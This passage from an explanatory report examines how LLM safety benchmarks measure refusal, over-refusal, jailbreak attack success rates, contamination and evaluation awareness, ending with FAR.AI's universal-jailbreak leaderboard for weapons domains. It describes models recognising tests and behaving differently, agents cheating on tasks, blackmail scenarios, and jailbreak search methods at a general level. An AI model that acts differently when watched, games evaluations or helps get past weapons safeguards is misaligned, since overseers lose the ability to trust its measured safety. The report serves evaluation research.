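Both rankings are defensible because they measure different things. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, model A would answer 5 of those and refuse 990 harmless requests, while model B would answer 20 harmful requests and refuse 99 harmless ones. Model B's 15 extra answers could matter more than model A's 891 extra refusals if the harmful requests were about biological weapons, but probably not if they were for rude jokes. *d′* doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is, so a buyer who can't change a model's threshold also needs to look at both error rates.

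Because *z* is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total before calculating the rates. With that adjustment, a model that refused all 450 XSTest prompts would have a *d′* of about −0.07, which is practically zero.

Small differences in *d′* are hard to measure, though. If the rates for models A and B came from XSTest, the difference of 0.24 between them would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.6. Model B's 1% would be only two or three refusals, and one more or fewer would noticeably change its *d′*.

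### What a safety instruction changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth used the method to test the effects of system prompts. They gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, such as instructions to answer directly, refuse harmful requests or ask for clarification, and varied how clear the instructions were. For ten of the models, the refusal analysis used 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest.

The models differed greatly in *d′*, but the system prompts mainly changed the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse harmful requests than when told to answer. Clearer instructions had a similar effect. The average criterion fell from 0.506 with vague instructions to 0.363 with explicit ones that also covered what to do when unsure, while *d′* rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. In the formulas, those averages correspond to a rise in refusals from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests and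 from about 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones. A company that adds such an instruction to its chatbot should therefore expect more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The study has some weaknesses. To save money, it tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. The adjustment for rates of 0% and 100% also limits how high *d′* can go in small samples. With 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, even a model that made no mistakes would score only 3.73. For the other models, all the harmless requests came from XSTest and two-thirds of the harmful ones came from HarmBench, so a model could tell some harmful requests from harmless ones by their style.

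The definition of refusal may matter even more. The analysis grouped together all responses that weren't refusals, including clarifying questions, which made up about a third of all responses in the wider study. A model that asked a would-be attacker why they wanted something would therefore count as not refusing. Llama 3.1 8B judged each response from its text alone. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%), and most of the disagreements involved responses that offered safe help instead of a full answer.

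### Whether refusal is one attribute

Scoring models with a single *d′*, as with a single refusal rate, assumes that refusing harmful requests is one tendency that varies in strength between models. If so, models that are better at refusing requests about weapons should also be better at refusing requests for harassment. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, which Stewart, Botter and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this assumption on HELM Safety's results for 81 models.

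Four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks contain harmful requests. Three of those four are saturated: SimpleSafetyTests, the harmful half of XSTest, and AnthropicRedTeam, a large collection of attacks by human testers. Their mean pass rates are between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passes almost every item. These sets may still be useful for weaker models, but they do little to distinguish these 81 models. HarmBench has a pass rate of 67%, so Stewart and colleagues used it for their tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists HarmBench as saturated too. The disagreement may come partly from the pass mark, since Stewart and colleagues passed a response only if both of HELM's judges gave it full marks.

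Saturation also affects HELM Safety's overall score, which is the mean of its five benchmarks. A 20-point gap between two models on HarmBench contributes only 4 points to the gap in their overall scores, and three of the other four benchmarks add almost nothing.

Simply comparing pass rates can't show whether HarmBench measures one attribute. If models refuse most requests for malware but few for song lyrics, the lyrics might involve a different attribute or might just be a harder test of the same one. *Item response theory*, which exam boards use to analyse test results, can help to distinguish these cases. It treats the models as students and the requests as exam questions. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each request has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability:

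P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of passing a request with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If the difficulty is 2 instead, its chance is 12%. In the multidimensional version, each model has several abilities, for example one for each type of request.

Stewart and colleagues fitted versions with different numbers of abilities to 80% of the results, then used them to predict the other 20%. They repeated this with five different splits. If one ability explained the results, adding more shouldn't improve the predictions much. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability predicted for the actual result. A lower log-loss is better.

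| Statistical model | Log-loss on held-out results |
|---|---|
| One ability | 0.470 |
| One ability, with a minimum pass rate for each request | 0.322 |
| Three abilities, for standard, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, for HarmBench's seven harm categories | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 means a typical probability of about 72% for the correct result, and 0.258 means about 77%. The three-ability version beat the best one-ability version in all five splits. Seven abilities did slightly better still, but Stewart and colleagues prefer three because the improvement is tiny for so many extra parameters. They conclude that one ability is too few, but don't claim that three is the true number.

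### The effect of copyright requests

Copyright requests, a quarter of the set, differ most from the rest. Abilities for standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while the ability for copyright requests correlates with the other two at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising danger. This explanation is plausible but less certain for HELM's version of the test, because the original HarmBench compares responses with the protected text, while HELM uses language models as judges, which may misjudge whether the lyrics in a response are genuine.

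Combining copyright requests with other requests in one score can badly mislead a buyer. Suppose there are 100 copyright requests and 300 others. A model that passes 20% of the copyright requests and 90% of the others scores 72.5%, the same as a model that passes 95% of the copyright requests and 65% of the others. A music publisher might prefer the second model, but most people who read the score as a measure of safety would want the first.

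Stewart and colleagues then removed the copyright requests to see whether one ability would explain the rest. Using separate abilities for standard and contextual requests still gave better predictions in every split, with an average log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. The improvement is small, raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 75% to about 76%. The comparison used the plain one-ability model because it is a special case of the two-ability model. On the full set, the plain model did much worse than the version with a minimum pass rate, so a stronger one-ability model might have narrowed the gap further.

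Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't establish two distinct attributes. A reasonable reading is that HarmBench's score mixes at least two things when it includes copyright, and that without copyright, a single score summarizes fairly well how these models respond to plain requests.

### Differences between developers

A second test compares models from different developers. If a request measures only the tendency to refuse, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability should be equally likely to pass it. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by ability and compared the two companies' pass rates within each band. They also simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference, to see how large a gap could arise by chance alone.

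Thirteen of the 398 requests showed a larger gap than that. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one request did. They leave the cause of this drop open. The other gaps may have come from mixing different types of request, but matching on narrower abilities could also hide real differences. If one company's models were better at refusing contextual requests, that strength would raise their contextual ability, and the comparison would then match them with equally strong models from the other company.

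The groups are also small, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. Models from one company share training methods, so they aren't really independent, and this may have made the gaps look more significant than they are. A comparison of closed and open-weight models found no such requests, although the closed models had a much higher average score (0.776 against 0.507), so a gap in average scores does not by itself imply that such requests exist.

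Both tests depend on HELM's two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, whose errors could create patterns unrelated to refusal. They also use a strict pass mark, which treats a slightly flawed response the same as full compliance. Stewart and colleagues studied one release of one benchmark and didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original judge or its jailbreaks. The findings apply only to refusals of plain requests, because HELM sends HarmBench's requests without jailbreaks, even though Kaiyom and colleagues describe HarmBench as HELM Safety's measure of jailbreaking.

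### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may also partly measure how capable a model is. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examines this in four agent benchmarks: AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what other agents did and decide which were unsafe. The study covers up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measures capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

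R-Judge has its own version of the refuse-everything problem. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that called every record unsafe would have perfect recall, and because 52.7% of the records really are unsafe, its F1 would be

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Llama 3.1 8B called almost everything unsafe, recognising only 4% of the safe records, and its F1 works out at about 0.70. The model o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but had nearly the same F1, 0.702.

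How closely R-Judge results track capability depends on the measure used. F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records recognised, calculated from the same responses, had a correlation of only 0.16.

The benchmarks also rank the models very differently. The table shows four of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, with 1 as the safest score.

| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent, resistance to injection | AgentHarm, safety |
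|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and one of the worst on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to weakness as an agent, because Wang and colleagues calculated safety as one minus the share of the harmful task completed. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore gets credit for safety, just like one that refuses. Running AgentHarm's harmless versions of the tasks would help distinguish failure from refusal.

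Wang and colleagues also checked whether the safety scores were related to success at ordinary customer-service tasks. After they adjusted for knowledge and reasoning, which had a correlation of 0.60 with success, none of the three safety scores had a detectable relationship with success. This doesn't show that safety and task success are independent, because with about 20 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. A moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. For AgentHarm, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.23.

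The study shows how unreliable small samples are. The R-Judge and AgentHarm scores of its first seven models seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The strongest relationship after adjusting for capability was between AgentHarm and a test that used StrongREJECT's requests with three jailbreaks, at 0.72. The interval is again wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, which suggests that a tendency to comply carries over to some degree from chat to tool use. More capable models did worse in fictional scenarios that gave them the chance to blackmail somebody or leak information (−0.44), so greater capability doesn't raise every safety score.

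### What a composite score can still claim

Defenders of composite scores can reply that a useful score doesn't have to measure a single attribute. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, which don't always rise together, and people still use it to compare one year with another. Kaiyom and colleagues chose benchmarks to cover different risks, so a lack of agreement between them is partly intended. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

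If a score's components are closely correlated, most sensible weights give a similar ranking. HarmBench's standard and contextual requests are probably correlated closely enough for this. The typical correlation between the agent benchmarks was only 0.22, so changing their weights could reorder the whole list.

The comparison with a price index is also limited because statisticians can base that index's weights on what households spend, but no such record shows how much a leaked password matters compared with a refused medical question. Whoever sets the weights for a safety index has to judge that, and a hospital and a games company could reasonably disagree with the result. If the publisher also releases the separate scores, each can apply its own weights. A composite score alone might help a company cut a list of 56 models to ten, but it can't show that one of those ten is safer than another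 on the particular risk the company cares about.

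## When scores can be compared, and what publication does to them

A company that compares two models, or two versions of its own chatbot, usually gets two failure rates and wants to know whether the lower one indicates a better system. Chouldechova and colleagues argue in a 2025 NeurIPS position paper that attack success rates (ASRs) often can't support that conclusion, because two rates with the same name may estimate different things.

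### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Patients receive either the standard treatment or a new one, and after three years 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. The difference describes these patients. Expecting the same difference in other patients is an inference, and calling the new treatment superior is also a judgement, because side effects and cost may matter too. If the trial had compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other, doctors would dismiss the result, however many patients took part. They show that papers on jailbreaks make comparisons of this kind.

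An ASR is also an estimate, and its meaning depends on the three things Chouldechova and colleagues require for a meaningful ASR: success criteria, a distribution of attack goals, and conditions for the attack. Together these form a *threat model*. For the shop's refund assistant, success might mean a refund above $50 without approval. The goals might be the kinds of fraud the shop sees, and the conditions might be that the attacker can send ten emails and doesn't know the assistant's instructions.

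Two ASRs are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and each ASR is a sound estimate of its own quantity (*measurement validity*). A confidence interval can't show whether either condition holds, because it accounts only for chance.

Including requests that aren't harmful is one threat to a benchmark's validity. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids. Seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been ordinary help with campaigning.

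Judge errors can also distort a comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both targets. If two models each fail half the time, a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly can still produce failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their jailbreak, which only changes output settings such as the temperature, had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But they collected eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got only one response per request.

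If an attack on some request works 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

An attack can therefore go from 1% to 98% without becoming any better.

To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests from MaliciousInstruct, this time collecting 49 responses per request under every setting. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, while many others became less likely to succeed, so the average hardly changed even though repeated attempts could succeed on more requests.

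The effect of repeated attempts therefore depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. The table shows three invented sets of 100 requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. It gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
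| 10% for ten requests, 0% for the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 100% for one request, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives the figures in the first row, along with a formula for converting an ASR after *K* attempts back to a rate per attempt:

*p* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/*K*).

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, as in the first row. In the last row, it would convert the 1% success rate after 392 attempts to about 0.003% per attempt, although the real average is 1%.

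Real requests vary in how likely they are to succeed. Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who found that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding on a single attempt, so the overall ASR rises much more slowly than it does for any one request. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a common family of curves for probabilities, the share of requests still unbroken after many attempts (*K*) shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−*a*), where *a* is small when many requests are nearly impossible. With *a* = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unbroken share (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5). Readers can estimate this curve if a tester publishes the number of successes for each request, but not from a single ASR.

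Repeating a plain request can also succeed almost as often as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, anyone who reports a new jailbreak's ASR after 50 attempts should also report the ASR for plain requests after 50 attempts.

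A rate after many attempts is worth measuring, as Promptfoo points out, but the number of attempts should match what the application allows. The 392nd attempt matters less to a service that suspends an account after five suspicious messages than to a company that releases a model for anyone to download. Promptfoo also recommends reporting the typical number of attempts before a success and what those attempts cost. Promptfoo has tried to implement many published attacks and says most papers leave out details needed to reproduce their attack success rates.

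### Sampling error

Two rates from the same threat model can still differ by chance. Five failures in 100 requests give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%, and zero failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. If one model fails on 5 of 100 requests and another on 10, the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, so the first model may not be safer. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 10% takes over 400 requests per model.

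Sending both models the same requests helps because the tester can then look only at the requests where their results differ. Suppose the second model in this example fails on the same five requests as the first, and on five more. If the models were equally safe, all five differences would favor the same model about 6% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the two separate rates give, but it is still weak.

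These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but in some corpora they aren't. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how similar the requests are within AdvBench and within HarmBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-copies of another. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equal-sized sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its requests duplicated at the looser threshold.

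Near-copies of the same request make a result look more precise than it is. If a set of 100 requests consists of 20 requests in five versions each, and a model always treats the versions alike, a test with no failures is evidence from only 20 requests. The true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

The same problem affects scanners that repeat their prompts. For example, garak's encoding test sends 84 prompts ten times each. If 40 of the 840 responses are hits, the failure rate is 4.8%, and treating the responses as independent gives an interval of about 3.5% to 6.4%. But if four prompts produced all the hits, one on every attempt, the effective sample is 84 prompts and the interval is about 2% to 12%. An attacker with ten attempts per prompt would then have succeeded on 4.8% of the prompts, compared with 48% if the hits had come from 40 different prompts. The pass rate is the same in both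 cases, so a team needs the log to tell them apart.

A hand-built set is usually too small to show whether a change has worked. Suppose the false approval probe gets a forbidden refund in 3 of 20 runs, and after a fix it gets none in 20. Even if the fix did nothing, all three failures would fall in the same batch of 20 about 23% of the time. The testers should run the probe more often or test the refund tool directly. They should also account for repeated attempts, since a fraudster who can send 50 emails has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once with an attack that works 1% of the time.

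### What outsiders can do with public prompts

Publishing a benchmark's prompts lets other people find faults in them. Chouldechova and colleagues could audit the political requests because Chu and colleagues had released them, and Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench because its prompts were public too. Publication also lets buyers run the test on their own applications.

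The main worry is that developers may train on the prompts. Researchers call the presence of test items in a model's training data *contamination*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes contamination as pervasive in capability benchmarks, with documented cases in GPT-4 and Llama 2. A model that has seen a maths problem and its answer can score well without being able to solve similar problems.

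Contamination is harder to define for refusals, because developers are supposed to train models to refuse harmful requests. If a developer trains a model on every request in a public benchmark, the model may become safer on those requests, but its score no longer shows how it handles requests the developer didn't have.

### The evidence on training and tuning

For safety benchmarks, most of the evidence is indirect. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's paper, says public prompt-injection sets such as BIPIA are "almost certainly" in the training data of modern attack detectors, but it assumes this because the sets circulate widely online. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges that some models on its leaderboard may have trained on its testers' earlier attacks. It also says the testers had practised on the same models, which could have made their new attacks more effective. These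 two effects would push scores in opposite directions, and Scale doesn't measure either.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, comes closer to a test. He ran ten guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot, on published prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while one of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points. The margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

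But the new prompts also differ from the published ones in style. Many present a harmful request as business or research, which would make them harder even for a classifier that had seen neither set. Young's counts also suggest that the published set includes several hundred ordinary, harmless conversations, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. The results show that accuracy on published prompts can be a very poor guide to accuracy on others. Young suspects contamination, but the study can't separate its effect from the effects of these differences.

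There is better evidence that models depend on familiar wording. Golchin and Wetter found that low failure rates on AdvBench and HarmBench depend heavily on how overtly the requests are worded. A model could learn this dependence without being trained on either set, because many other sets of harmful requests are just as blunt.

*aiXamine* (2026) reports that Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of a test called WildGuard and below 70 in three others, and that its successor closed part of the gap. The paper interprets such gaps between categories as overfitting, with models memorising familiar risks instead of learning to judge the context. This is possible, but some categories may be harder than others, and developers may choose to permit more in some of them.

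None of these studies tests directly for contamination. A direct test would need new requests written by the same people to the same specification as the published ones. If models released before publication did equally well on both sets, and later models did better only on the published set, the most likely explanation would be training on the published prompts.

### Models that recognise a test

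A model might also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Some models mention this in their reasoning before they answer. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured how often this happened in QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3, on benchmarks that included AgentHarm, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. The reasoning mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. For OLMo 3, the rate on SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT was much higher after the final training stage, reinforcement learning, than after the two earlier stages.

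A model's internal activity can also indicate that it is being tested, even when its responses don't mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used a simple classifier to read the internal activity of six open-weight models. Given one benchmark prompt and one prompt from a real conversation, the classifier picked out the benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The classifier may partly be detecting differences in style, since the real conversations didn't resemble the benchmarks.

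OLMo 3's 32B model mentioned a test in about 6% of the responses that Heidari and colleagues collected, well below the lowest rate that Feng and colleagues report for any model. The two studies used different judges and slightly different versions of the model, which may explain some of the gap. Openly harmful requests may also be easier to recognise as a test than questions about honesty.

It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's refusal score. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that responses which mention a test are more likely to be refusals. This is only a correlation, since an alarming request could make the model both suspect a test and refuse. Feng and colleagues found that in QwQ-32B, the written remark itself explained little of the link with refusal.

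The kind of test described in a model's reasoning may also affect how often it complies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that, on FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in ordinary use.

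In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, though only moderately well. They also presented HarmBench's requests in different framings, and 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant change in behaviour, with compliance rising by up to 30 points. If they used the usual 5% threshold without a correction, chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Their measures of awareness were mostly unrelated to one another, so Nayan and colleagues warn against using any single one to predict how safely a model behaves in deployment.

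Some evaluators already treat it as a serious problem when models recognize that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

Keeping the prompts secret wouldn't solve this, because a model could recognise a new request by its style. A model may also remember a published request, but these studies don't show how much publication adds to the problem.

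### Hidden and private prompts

Several benchmarks, including AgentHarm, AILuminate and FORTRESS, publish some of their prompts and hide the rest. If the operator divides the prompts at random, the two parts should be equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably trained on it, or on something very similar. The operator can publish this comparison without revealing any hidden prompts, but the comparison needs many prompts to be reliable. With 500 prompts in each part and failure rates of about 10%, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 4 points. With 70 public prompts and 30 hidden ones, it can produce a gap of 13 points.

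Testing a commercial model with a hidden prompt also makes the prompt less secret, because the model's developer receives the text. Operators then depend on the developer not to collect the prompt and train on it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps all its test items private to prevent them from entering training data. In early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two measure how well a model's safeguards resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Each covers 54 models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The table lists the newest models with results on both and includes a third benchmark, which measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks.

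| Model | Report date | Chemical weapons, break within one attempt | Biological weapons, break within one attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Stating the number of attempts makes these figures much easier to interpret. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests are much harder to get past the safeguards than others. The earlier figure of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, also from Gray Swan, was for prompt injection within 15 attacks, so it can't show whether Argon is safer than Neon.

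Gray Swan's public competitions also report a rate per attempt, but an attempt is a single message from a human tester. In the November 2026 competition, this rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures aren't comparable with the benchmark results either, because a benchmark attack may take several messages.

As with the hidden parts of AILuminate and FORTRESS, outsiders can't check Gray Swan's prompts for duplicates or borderline requests. They also can't rerun the test on their own application.

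Readers can't check Gray Swan's results by repeating the test. This matters more because the company has commercial ties to companies it scores. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, announces that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform. Gray Swan also appears to be scoring its own work, since on 2 December 2026 the tracker added results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Gray Swan has a published independence policy, and none of this shows that its results are wrong.

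The case for keeping prompts secret is strongest for jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, because publishing prompts that work would help attackers. It is weaker for requests that anyone could think of. An operator that keeps its prompts secret could still allow some outside checking by letting an independent auditor read them in confidence, or by publishing them once it has replaced them.

### Renewal and retirement

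Replacing a benchmark's prompts regularly limits how long a developer can benefit from training on any one set. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) does this for AIR-Bench, using several language models to write new prompts as governments add rules on AI. This takes far less human review than the original benchmark did, so it is easier to repeat, but faulty prompts may be more likely to get through.

The renewed prompts are harder on average, and the largest drops in score were among the more compliant models. If contamination had raised the old scores, the largest drops might be expected among models that refused most of the old requests. This is weak evidence against contamination as the main cause of the drops, but it doesn't rule it out for any particular model.

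Old and new scores also can't be compared directly when a test's difficulty changes, as happens when garak adds new attacks. To compare them, the operator has to run both versions on some of the same models. The same applies to Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, now in version 2.0.

Operators also retire benchmarks. Scale AI marks its adversarial robustness leaderboard as deprecated as of January 2025. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote its 1,000 prompts, most of which didn't target a particular model. Buyers can still use the old ranking to compare the models on it with each other, but not with models released since.

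## Direct comparisons of fixed prompts, automated search and human testers

Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners on the same models, but their results can't show whether plain requests would have been enough or whether a skilled person would have found more. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering these questions in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, which launched the leaderboard in July 2026 with tests of four commercial models.

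Researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so they tried only 1,500. The software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

Timm and colleagues tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They call an attack a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests (54 of 72). To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than half at either stage.

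The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain. The second column gives the results for the same requests without any attack, where a model failed if it complied at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | Plain requests answered | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 (4.2%) | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77.0%) |
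| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 (0.3%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 (0.3%) | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored the same on a benchmark of plain requests, and they differed only under attack. Timm and colleagues describe the expert's total as roughly ten times that of random search. Because the expert had half as many attempts, the ratio of their rates is larger, about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini.

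Random search was still good at showing where a model was weak. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the average success rates of the random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more effective rather than finding new ones. However, the expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques as the software, and so had little chance of discovering a new kind of weakness.

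### What the expert did and what a zero means

The expert specified all 500 attacks in advance, and the software ran them without adapting to the replies. The comparison therefore measures how much experience helps in choosing a fixed set of attacks, which is closer to curating a scanner's corpus than to live red teaming. Timm and colleagues also left out automated methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's response. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but cost too much to run on this scale.

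The zeros for Claude and GPT are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such combinations is probably below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000. The expert's 500 failed attacks are probably stronger evidence, since similar choices worked so often on Grok and Gemini, but one person chose them and the result has no meaningful margin of error.

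The counts also depend on the judge, which uses GPT-5.4-mini to check whether a response complies, whether it addresses the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. On 600 responses labelled by FAR.AI's red-teamers, the judge agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. All three figures were calculated after a review of the 84 responses on which judge and labeller had disagreed. Agreement was 86% before the review, which could only raise it because nobody rechecked the responses on which they had agreed.

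The judge's high miss rate makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it sounds. If the same error rates applied to every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to record 75% (0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75). The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. For Claude and GPT, the labelled sample came from older versions and contained no successful attacks, so it can't show how often the judge would miss one. But people found no successes among the 200 randomly drawn responses in that sample, so the judge is unlikely to have missed many. The judge doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so none of these counts measures how much an attacker would gain.

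The leaderboard also compares complete services, including any filters, rather than models alone. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before Claude Fable 5 could respond. Biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model, and it was also where the services for Gemini and Grok blocked at least 80% of plain requests. Filters may explain much of that result, but they can't easily explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance, because its service blocked less than 3% of plain requests about chemical weapons.

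### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline cost is $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each figure is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so the search must have cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

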